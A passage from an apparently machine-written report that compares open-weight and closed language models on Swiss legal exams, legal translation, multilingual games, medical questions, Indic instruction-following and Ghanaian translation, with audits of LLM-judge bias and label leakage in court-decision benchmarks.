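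Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the instructions for the judges and revised them until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's grading of a sample. Each judge receives the question, the professor's answer and the answer to be graded. It briefly explains how the two answers differ, then gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An answer that deals correctly with two of the professor's four points should get about 0.5. Wrong or invented references to statutes lower the score.

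The closed GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B grade every answer separately. A model's final result is the average of the lowest score each answer receives, multiplied by 100. Using the lowest score offsets lenient grading by some judges. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o's grades were on average 1.2 points higher than those of human experts.

Fan and colleagues then checked the judges against three Swiss lawyers from their own team, who independently graded the same 50 answers. This took each lawyer about ten hours. Their grades differed from each other by an average of almost two points out of ten, so even these experts did not agree closely.

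The check used the alternative annotator test of Calderon, Reichart and Dror. The researchers compared the judges with each of the three lawyers in turn. The judges' grade was closer than that lawyer's to the average of the other two lawyers' grades on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. A grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have been closer on only about half of them. The judges passed without the test's usual allowance for a model's lower cost.

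The three judges combined did better than any one of them alone. GPT-4o significantly outperformed two of the three lawyers, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B outperformed none. Together, the two open-weight judges passed only with the allowance. A court or university could probably use these two to grade answers without a closed model, but with less confidence.

Fifty answers are enough to show that the judges grade roughly as a lawyer would, but not that they can reliably rank two models whose answers are almost equally good.

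### Open and closed models on the exam questions

Fan and colleagues tested 35 models on 2,541 of the open questions and kept the other 300 as examples for prompts. The table shows ten of the models, with the official score and the average grade from each judge:

| Model | Type | Official score (lowest grade) | GPT-4o's grade | DeepSeek-V3's grade | Qwen3-32B's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 70.2 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
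| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 67.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 62.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 57.5 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | open-weight | 57.4 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | closed | 55.4 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open-weight | 51.7 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 43.1 | 48.9 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
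| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 40.0 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| Apertus-70B | open-weight | 34.7 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 50.6 |

Whether the best open-weight model matches closed models depends on which closed model it is compared with. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was five months older, but scored almost 13 points below GPT-5, which was one month older.

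GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4.1 is not. DeepSeek's version without this step scored 56.0, 1.5 points below GPT-4.1. Among these models, the gap between open and closed was therefore small for non-reasoning models and large for reasoning models.

The tie with GPT-4.1 depends on the grading method. Each judge on its own put GPT-4.1 ahead, by 3.2 points (GPT-4o), 3.4 points (DeepSeek-V3) and 0.4 points (Qwen3-32B), and the lead disappears only in the official score. The judges seem to have disagreed more about GPT-4.1's answers, and the more they disagree, the further the lowest grade falls below the average. The standard errors are about half a point, and a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.0 to 1.2 points if the two scores are independent, so the models would pass an equivalence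 test with a margin of two points. That interval reflects only the choice of questions, not the method of grading.

GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does not depend on the scoring rule. It ranges from 10.5 to 13.1 points across the three judges.

Newer closed models do not always score higher than older ones. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2 points below DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Fan and colleagues do not explain this. They limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens per question, including the reasoning, so some answers may have been incomplete. GPT-5 nano, another reasoning model, scored 27.3, against 43.7 for the older GPT-4.1 nano. If the limit was the cause, the result is weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro's legal knowledge.

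The size of an open-weight model was a poor guide to its score. Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4 on difficult medical diagnoses, scored 14 points below GPT-4o here and less than 2 points above Google's Gemma 3 12B, which is about a thirtieth of its size. Apertus-70B, the Swiss model with public training data, did poorly on the Swiss exams, scoring 7 points below Llama 3.3 70B, which has as many parameters. A user who needs a strictly open-source model would lose far more points than one who only needs open weights.

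These scores have no human baseline. Fan and colleagues tried to compare the models with law students but decided that the comparison would be unfair, because students write short answers under time pressure and the judges' grades matched the experts' less well on students' answers than on the models' answers. A score of 70 means that the strictest judge found, on average, about 70% of the professor's answer in the model's answer, which is not the same as an exam mark of 70.

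### Multiple-choice questions

The multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, so they are a useful check on the open questions. Each question lists two to five legal statements, and the model must choose the option that correctly identifies the true ones. With 16 options, a random guess is right about 6% of the time.

A later version of the paper, from 2026, gives results for newer models on the 16-option questions. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 52.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus 43.8%. Fan and colleagues do not say whether Qwen3.5-plus's weights are public, and Alibaba has kept some of its "Plus" models closed. Among the models that clearly have open weights, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with 41.2% in reasoning mode. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two other open-weight models from China, scored 39.0% and 35.7%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 29.7% and Apertus-70B 11.7%.

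DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 11 points behind the two leading closed models, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Its gap to GPT-5 on the open questions was similar, so biased judges probably did not cause that earlier gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 also tied with GPT-5 mini, a smaller closed model that scored 41.0%. The newest models in the published results date from early 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger ones since. Fan and colleagues plan to add later models to a public leaderboard.

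Even the number of options can create a tie. The researchers took 385 of the questions and gave each 4, 8, 16 and 32 options without changing the statements:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
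| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4.1 when questions had four answer options but was 10 points behind when they had 32. More options make it harder to find the answer by ruling out the obviously wrong ones, so a four-option test can hide a difference in legal knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed close to GPT-4.1 throughout.

All groups of models did better in English than in German. With four options per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.2% of the English questions and 64.9% of the German ones correctly. When the same 385 questions had 32 options, it answered 49.6% and 27.6% correctly. The German exams also differ in content, so part of this gap may come from harder material. Models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law. On the open-ended questions, small models, most of them open-weight, had the largest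 drop from English to German, and some mixed languages or wrote nonsense.

For a rough human comparison, a bachelor's student of law and a jurist with doctoral-level training answered 30 four-option questions on Swiss law. The student got 60% right and the jurist 80%. GPT-5 got 62.7% on the full set of four-option questions. With only two people and 30 questions, this is weak evidence that an expert still did better than the models of 2025.

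### Swiss legal translation

Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, and some of them also in Romansh and English, so translation tests can compare a model's output with an official translation. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 aligned texts from Swiss laws, from headnotes (short summaries of leading Supreme Court decisions) and from the court's press releases.

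The translations were scored in two ways. Overlap measures such as METEOR count how many words a translation shares with the official one, with some credit for synonyms and different word endings. Model-based measures use a language model to assess the meaning. In one of these, GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4o looks for errors in each translation and turns them into a score of up to 100.

The table shows the best model of each kind, with two scores for laws and two for headnotes:

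| Model | Type | Laws, GPT-4o's score | Laws, METEOR | Headnotes, GPT-4o's score | Headnotes, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | closed, reasoning | 91.1 | 55.9 | 93.5 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 85.7 | 52.2 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | open-weight, built for translation | 85.1 | 57.1 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | open-weight, fine-tuned on Swiss texts | 80.8 | 64.4 | 82.6 | 66.6 |
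| Qwen2.5-14B | open-weight, not fine-tuned | 63.0 | 34.3 | 69.9 | 47.1 |

Niklaus and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the small open-weight models considerably, but not enough to match the best closed models. When GPT-4o graded the translations, the best fine-tuned model scored about 5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on laws and 6 points below on headnotes.

On METEOR the order is reversed, with the fine-tuned Qwen model well ahead of both closed models. It was trained on the federal translators' work and probably used their vocabulary more often. For a government that wants consistent terminology across its laws, this may matter more than a few points on GPT-4o's score. A reader who only wants to understand a foreign law would probably care more about the meaning.

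MADLAD-400-7B, a translation model from Google, came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on laws but was 8 points behind on headnotes. Swiss laws are available online in several languages, so the training data for any of these models may have included the official translations.

Larger open-weight models performed about as well as most closed ones without fine-tuning. Averaged over all three kinds of text, Llama 3.1 405B scored 81.6 on GPT-4o's measure, compared with 80.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80.3 for GPT-4o itself and 85.8 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. In the law exams too, the best open-weight model tied with ordinary closed models and trailed a closed reasoning model.

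An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, tried to bring this kind of reasoning to small open-weight models. Such models suit legal offices that have to keep documents on their own machines. The study, published in July 2026, used the laws from SwiLTra-Bench and three models: Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate 40,000 sentences and write out its reasoning, and kept the half whose translations were closest to the official ones. They then trained each small model in three ways:

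- Simple fine-tuning showed the model sentences with their official translations.
- Fine-tuning with reasoning added DeepSeek-R1's written steps.
- Reinforcement learning let the model write four translations of each sentence after reasoning about it, and rewarded those with the most overlap with the official text.

Their main quality measure was COMET, a trained model that compares a translation with both the source and the official version. Only reinforcement learning raised it:

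| Model | No extra training | Simple fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.1 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 83.1 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 85.9 and GPT-4o 85.4, so the best small model remained nearly 3 points behind. Mistral Small, an open-weight model about twice the size of Gemma, scored 84.4 without extra training. An office with enough memory to run Mistral Small would do better to use it than to train a smaller model.

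Simple fine-tuning did not help here, although it helped a lot in the earlier study. The newer models may have needed it less, since they were already better at translation. An and colleagues also trained on far fewer examples than Niklaus and colleagues did.

A legal expert graded 240 of the translations from 1 to 10, and the automatic scores barely correlated with these grades. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.24 for COMET and 0.05 for ChrF, the overlap measure used as the reward in reinforcement learning. One expert's grades may be noisy, and correlations are low when most translations are of similar quality. Even so, a lead of a point or two on COMET is weak evidence that a lawyer would prefer the translation, and Gemma's gain of 0.6 points may make no practical difference.

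### Hong Kong judgments

*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) compared 13 models on translation from English into Traditional Chinese. The test data were 11,099 sentence pairs from 344 judgments of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal, dated 1997 to 2022, and their professional translations. The paper used two set-ups. In the simple one, a model translated each sentence on its own. In the other, also called TransLaw, copies of the same model played seven roles. One coordinated the work, one looked up terms in the Department of Justice's legal glossary and one translated. The other four checked the meaning, terms, citations and style, and sent the translation back for correction up to three times.

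The scores below come from xCOMET, a relative of COMET:

| Model | Type | Translating alone | With TransLaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 69.4 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | open-weight | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| ChatGPT | closed | 66.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-14B | open-weight | 65.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatLaw-33B | open-weight, specialised in law | 62.5 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o led the best open-weight model by about 2 points, both with and without TransLaw. TransLaw itself added about 16 points to every model in the table, and Qwen-14B with it scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o without it. A translation office that can organise its work this way therefore has much more to gain from the workflow than from switching to GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from the glossary, since Qwen-14B's score fell by almost 5 points when the researchers removed it.

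Xuan and Kit write that all the open models performed slightly below the closed ones, but their results show two DeepSeek models ahead of ChatGPT. The model specialised in law did worse than several general ones. The study included no open-weight or closed model that is recent by 2026 standards, so its 2-point gap is weak evidence about current ones.

Ten certified legal translators then graded three translations of a single judgment, split into 200 passages, without knowing the source of each. The three were the official human translation, one by GPT-4o alone and one by GPT-4o with TransLaw. TransLaw received the highest grades for legal accuracy, while the human translation was graded higher for coherence and style. The translators saw no translation by an open-weight model, so only the automatic scores support the comparison between open and closed models. Those scores depend partly on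 closeness to the official translation, which the translators graded as less legally accurate than TransLaw's on this judgment.

### How far to trust the model judges

A model judge might favour its own answers or those of its maker's other models, which would make OpenAI's closed models look better than they are in a test with an OpenAI judge. Fan and colleagues report such a bias in two of their judges, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, because each graded some models from its own family higher than the other judges did.

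The figures are less clear evidence of favouritism than this suggests. GPT-4o graded GPT-5 only 0.5 points higher than the next most generous judge did, but it graded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.5 points higher. GPT-4o's grades alone would have put Gemini first, ahead of GPT-5. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.7, which is 11 points more than either of the other judges gave them. But it also graded GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, 12.5 points higher than the next judge did. Qwen3-32B appears to be lenient with weak answers in general, so the data cannot show how much of the 11-point difference is favouritism.

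Counting only the lowest grade prevents a single generous judge from raising the result, but a biased judge can still lower it by marking down a rival's answers. DeepSeek-V3 graded both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp more strictly than the other two judges did, so there is no sign that it favoured DeepSeek's models.

The Swiss translation scores are more exposed to judge bias because they rely on GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o scored Llama 3.1 405B's translations higher than its own. It gave the top score to o1, another OpenAI model, but o1 also came first on xCOMET, a metric that OpenAI does not make. Favouritism towards o1 is possible but cannot explain all of its lead.

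Judges may also be less accurate outside English. In LEXam, the correlation between GPT-4o's and the lawyers' grades was 0.92 for English answers and 0.76 for German ones. The other three judges in this comparison also agreed more closely with the lawyers in English. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of language on the gap between the judges' and the lawyers' grades, and concluded that the judges are consistent across the two languages. They had only 13 English and 37 German answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

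Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested LLM judges in English, Spanish and Basque. They used 500 answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and had them translated. Without special training, small open-weight judges with 8 billion parameters agreed poorly with the intended scores, with average correlations of 0.60 in English, 0.47 in Spanish and 0.57 in Basque. Training on graded examples in all three languages raised these to 0.79, 0.79 and 0.77. With such training, small judges could compete with closed models, but only when the training examples resembled the test. Otherwise, a large model without extra training did better.

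In one comparison, judges trained with English grading instructions reached a correlation of 0.73, while those trained with translated instructions reached 0.56. LEXam gives its judges English instructions even for German answers, which is probably the better choice.

Few researchers take such precautions. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed papers from the main archive of language-technology research. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges, 33 used them to grade work in several languages or in languages with little training data. The results were often inconsistent, and judges tended to overrate answers in languages with less training data. Most studies relied on a single judge. The survey lists only one that combined the verdicts of several judges, the Swiss translation study by Niklaus and colleagues.

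## Tests across many languages, including small ones

Nearly all the close results so far come from languages with plenty of text online, such as German and English. The main exception is the privacy-policy test, where GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to GPT-4o in all 24 official EU languages, but the models only had to recognise kinds of data in a formulaic document. Other tests require writing in a small language, or include languages from Africa and South Asia. A closed model comes first in all of these tests, though the size of its lead depends heavily on which open-weight models the researchers chose.

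### Fourteen games in 30 languages

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, August 2026) tests nine models on 14 games in 30 languages: the 24 official EU languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Each model plays with copies of itself. In Taboo, one copy describes a word without using any of the words on a forbidden list, and another copy guesses it. In other games, the copies negotiate over a set of items or describe a picture to each other. A program runs and scores the games, so the test needs no model judge or reference answers. Adding a language only requires translating the instructions and word lists.

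The program ends a game early if a player breaks the rules on how to answer. A model's score in a language is the share of games it completes multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. In Irish, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 76.4% of its games with an average quality of 53.0 out of 100, so its score is 0.764 × 53.0, or 40.5. GPT-5.4 completed 92.9% with an average quality of 91.3, which gives a score of about 85.

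The table shows the average over all 30 languages and the scores in four of them:

| Model | Type | Average | English | Estonian | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 88.8 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 78.9 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 62.6 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 58.5 | 64.8 | 58.1 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
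| Nemotron-3-Ultra | open-weight | 53.0 | 68.2 | 39.8 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | open-weight | 50.3 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | open-weight | 46.9 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open-weight | 40.5 | 54.6 | 31.5 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | open-weight | 16.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Both closed models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages. Claude, the weaker of the two, led the best open-weight model by 5.6 points (Greek) to 35.8 points (Irish).

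On these games, Claude led the best open-weight model in the large languages too, by 16.2 points in English and 15.4 in German. Its lead was about the same in Lithuanian (14.6), Estonian (16.3) and Latvian (18.0), and smaller in Maltese (11.3). Irish was the only official language where the lead was far wider than in English. The next widest was in Slovak, at 22.7 points.

These gaps are calculated using the best open-weight model for each language. An EU institution that used one open-weight model for all its languages would face larger gaps. Nemotron, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, is the best open-weight model in English but scores 35 points lower in Maltese. GLM-5.2 drops by 20 points and Claude by 9, while GPT-5.4 does not drop.

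The open-weight models' scores dropped most in games that depend on vocabulary. In Taboo, Nemotron scored 98 in English and 7 in Irish, while GLM-5.2 fell from 92 to 30 and Claude only from 98 to 85. In a game about finding a route on a map, which needs fewer words, Nemotron and GLM-5.2 each scored about 25 points lower in Irish than in English.

### Problems with the game scores

Hakimov and colleagues ran each model once in each language, with settings that make the answers vary, so differences of a few points mean little. Some games also seem to be faulty in particular languages. All nine models scored between 0 and 5 on a sorting game called Clean Up in Spanish and Portuguese, although GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 on it in every other language, so those two versions probably contain a mistake. The low scores take about 7 points off GPT-5.4's overall score in both languages and explain why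 Spanish appears to be Claude's worst EU language.

GPT-5.2 translated the games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the translations. The researchers used models from two companies so that one would catch the other's errors. They tested neither model, but the two closed models they did test come from the same companies, and the wording may suit those two slightly better than the others. Native speakers checked the translations in only six languages, which did not include Irish or Maltese. The Irish games must at least be playable, since GPT-5.4 completed 93% of them.

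The comparison also does not separate the effect of openness from that of size. Apertus, the Swiss model with public training data, was tested only in a version with 8 billion parameters, so its score of 16.0 is weak evidence of what a larger model of this kind could do. Size does not fully explain the scores, because Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, scored below two open-weight models with 26 and 35 billion. Because of budget and time, the researchers also left out EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, EU-funded models that are the most relevant to a European institution. The test covered only seven open-weight models, so it cannot rule out that some open-weight model serves all the EU's languages.

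None of the games is a specialist task. On GPQA Diamond, an English test of graduate-level science questions, the developers report 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 91.2% for GLM-5.2, while on the games in English the two models are 26 points apart. The games are probably more relevant to a lawyer who wants a model to hold a long conversation under strict rules, and tests like GPQA to one who wants answers to single questions.

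### Medical questions in twelve languages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested specialist knowledge directly. They took six sets of medical questions with fixed answers, written in English or Spanish, and translated them with Claude models to give 12 language versions of each. They then ran 12 closed and 44 open-weight models on every set five times. Across all sets and languages, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 77.3% of questions correctly, GPT-5 76.0%, GPT-OSS-120B 74.7% and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 74.6%.

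These averages hide large differences between languages. The table shows the percentage of right answers on HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish exams for health-care jobs:

| Language | GPT-5 (closed) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Swahili | 87 | 88 | 84 | 78 |
| Zulu | 80 | 84 | 77 | 76 |
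| Yoruba | 72 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| Wolof | 57 | 78 | 66 | 53 |

GPT-OSS-120B was 1.5 points behind GPT-5 in German and 8.9 points behind in Swahili. The gap was also wider in Swahili on a second test set, MedNLI, a clinical version of XNLI with the same three possible answers. In one of the five runs, both models scored 86% in German, but GPT-5 led by 81% to 71% in Swahili. A hospital that compared them only in German would have missed this gap.

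The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 does not grow steadily as languages get smaller. It was wider in Swahili than in Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, although Swahili has far more speakers than Wolof. Both models did badly in Wolof, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 26% on MedNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

The gap between open and closed models depends as much on which models are compared as on the language. DeepSeek-R1 was within three points of GPT-5 in German, Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba. In Wolof it beat GPT-5 by eight points and came second among all 56 models, about 12 points behind Gemini. Across the 12 languages, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly tied, at 84.2% and 84.0%, but Gemini led GPT-OSS-120B by 25 points in Wolof. GPT-5 might do better at its normal settings, because Yang and colleagues ran it with as little reasoning as its settings allow, while DeepSeek-R1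 always reasons.

The African-language versions of the questions may contain errors. The researchers gave their translation system a medical dictionary that covered only the eight larger languages. Medical experts reviewed samples in Swahili and Yoruba as part of a check on six languages that excluded Wolof and Zulu. Gemini scored 78% in Wolof, so most of the questions are answerable, and translation errors cannot explain most of the other models' drop.

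### Instructions in 14 Indic languages

Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, tested whether models obey simple instructions, such as to write a certain number of paragraphs or to use a given word twice. A program checks the answer. In one half of the test, the researchers translated an existing English set of instructions into 14 languages of South Asia and had native speakers remove the bad translations. This left 321 instructions that exist in every language, with these results:

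| Model | Type | English | Hindi | Odia | Sanskrit | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 95.3 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 95.0 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 88.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight | 91.6 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 72.0 |

Llama trailed GPT-5 by 17 points in the Indic languages but by only 3.4 points in English, which is within the margin of error for 321 questions. This is the clearest case of two models scoring about the same in English but not in other languages. Gemma, which was further behind in English, held up better in Hindi. The open-weight models were fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier, and the test did not include DeepSeek or GPT-OSS.

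Translated instructions can be unnatural. Some, for example, ask for an answer to begin with a word that the grammar of the language would not put first. For the other half of the test, Jayakumar and colleagues therefore collected native texts in each language and had Gemini 2.5 write instructions based on them. The order of the models changed. GPT-5 led with 75.9%, but the open-weight Qwen3 14B scored 70.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 62.6%.

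The native half is still not a better guide to language ability, because the program checks only whether the answer obeys the rule. A nonsensical answer with the right number of sentences passes. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, followed only 18% of the translated instructions but 53% of the native ones. That was a higher share of the native ones than the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse managed, though Cohere built Aya Expanse for multilingual use. The native half also covers only six kinds of instruction, all about keywords or length. Its results are weak evidence that Qwen writes better Tamil or Marathi than Gemini.

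### Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages

Models handle some languages so poorly that the comparison between open and closed models hardly matters yet. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on translation between English and 43 languages of Ghana. Major translation benchmarks had covered only one of these, Twi. The texts are Bible verses, because a Bible website was the only source with so many of the languages. The score is the average of two overlap measures, BLEU and chrF, which both run from 0 to 100.

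Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 23.2. Kimi K2, the best open-weight model, scored 20.9, only 2.3 points behind GPT-4.1. None of these models is good enough to rely on. Moore and colleagues also measured how evenly each model performed across the languages, and no model combined a high score with consistent results.

Siwu and Nkonya are both small languages, but Siwu had the highest average score across the models, at 25.7, and Nkonya had the lowest, at 11.7. A language's number of speakers therefore does not reliably predict how well models translate it. The models' training data may have included some of these Bible translations, which would raise the scores. Even if it did not, a model that can translate scripture may fail to translate the words that a clinic or a court in Ghana uses.

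### Why closed models do better in small languages

The amount of text available for training is the most common explanation. Hakimov and colleagues counted the words in two public collections of web text. English has about 35 trillion, while Irish and Maltese have fewer than 2 billion each. They then ranked the languages by amount of web text and by game score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rho was 0.72 for the open-weight models. It was 0.03 and 0.06 for the two closed models, so they did about as well in languages with little web text as in those with a lot.

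This is a correlation, and languages with more web text also tend to belong to richer countries, which offer AI companies a bigger market. The open-weight scores also rose with the economic weight of a language, though for most of the seven models the link was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 64.3 in Maltese and 37.8 in Irish, although the two languages have similarly little web text. Part of that difference may be chance, since each score comes from one run, but the amount of text alone cannot explain it.

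The faulty Spanish and Portuguese games also affect these figures, because they lower the scores in two languages with a lot of web text, especially for the strongest models. The true link for the closed models is therefore probably a little stronger than 0.03 and 0.06, but it is unlikely to be strong, since GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English. The researchers also point out that Serbian scored higher than Spanish with a seventieth of the text, but the difference is only 1.3 points and the faulty Spanish game probably explains it.

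Hakimov and colleagues conclude that closed models must learn small languages from something other than public web pages, and suggest that Europe could use public broadcasting archives in the same way. This is plausible but untested. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether they bought text, generated it with other models, or made better use of the same web pages. Differences in how models split words into tokens are a less likely cause, because all the models in the game study, open and closed, split words in small languages into more pieces. This makes the models more expensive to run in those languages.

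Two DeepSeek models provide better evidence that training after the first stage matters. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, so they were first trained on the same text, but DeepSeek trained R1 further as a reasoning model. On HeadQA, R1 was only half a point better than V3 in German, but 13 points better in Zulu and 15 in Wolof. Reasoning did not help every model in this way. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B gained 17 points in Swahili with reasoning turned on, but scored about 27% in Zulu with or without it. Reasoning may help only when a model is already good enough at the language to interpret the question.

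Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of tuning directly by training small open-weight models on medical questions in all 12 languages. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 43.8% to 62.2% across all six sets, with the largest gains in the African languages. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the format, because some of the training questions came from the same collections as the test. The tuned model still scored well below GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers cannot publish its weights because privacy rules cover some of the training data.

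Tuning for a specialist field can also make a model worse in small languages. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B, scored 6 points higher than the original on HeadQA in German, but its score in Swahili fell from 32% to 7%. A hospital or court that tunes an open-weight model for its own field would need to retest the model in every language it will be used in.

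## Audits of the tests: when a tie does not show equality

Two models may get the same score because they are equally good, or because the test cannot detect the difference between them. In 2026, several researchers checked tests for this problem by searching the texts for hidden answers, re-marking stored answers under different rules, and calculating the smallest difference the data could reveal. Their results matter especially for multilingual legal text, because court decisions are a cheap source of labelled documents in many languages.

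### Answers printed in court decisions

Many courts publish their decisions in online registries, along with details such as the type of court, the form of the document and the area of law. Researchers can use these details as labels without paying lawyers to read the decisions. But the text of a decision often states the label, a problem known as label leakage. For example, a ruling of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases opens with the words "Cour de cassation", so a model can name the type of court by copying them.

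*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured the leakage in native decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Nine models had to identify the type of court or case, the form of the document, or the area of law. For France, they also had to predict the outcome of a case from its facts. Twelve of these classification tests gave usable results, with about 500 to 1,000 decisions each.

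Ovcharov first wrote a keyword scan, a program that uses no language model. It searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it returns the most common label. On a Dutch test that asks whether a document is a judgment (*uitspraak*) or an advisory opinion (*conclusie*), the scan was right 96% of the time, while always giving the same answer would score 50%. The scan reached 84% on French court types and 66% on Polish judgment forms, where always giving the same answer would score 33%. On the Polish test, no language model beat the scan by more than about seven points.

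Most of this leakage is natural, since a decision normally names its court and its form, but some came from the way the texts were collected. The Lithuanian registry had added a header giving the case type to every document. Removing the header lowered the scan's score on case types from 75% to 49%, and Ovcharov then reran the models on the cleaned texts.

A successful scan shows that the answer is available, but not that the models use it. Ovcharov therefore replaced every grammatical form of the label names in the same decisions with a placeholder and ran the same models on them again. This control covered the six tests in which the scan had done better than always giving the most common label. After masking, the scan no longer did.

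Eight of the nine models lost accuracy significantly in at least four of the six tests. The largest loss was on the Dutch test, where the open-weight Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. Only Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, hardly changed. It stayed within a point of its original score in five tests and lost 4.2 points in the Czech one.

### How leakage changes the comparison of open and closed models

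Leakage makes weak models look as good as strong ones. With the label names in the text, all nine models scored between 99.4% and 100% on the Dutch test. With the names masked, their scores ran from 52.3% to 99.9%. The spread between the best and worst model widened in all six tests. The table compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one, by accuracy:

| Test | Open-weight, names shown | Closed, names shown | Open-weight, names masked | Closed, names masked |
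|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, document form | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| French, court type | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| French, document form | 77.5% | 75.2% | 65.7% | 74.5% |
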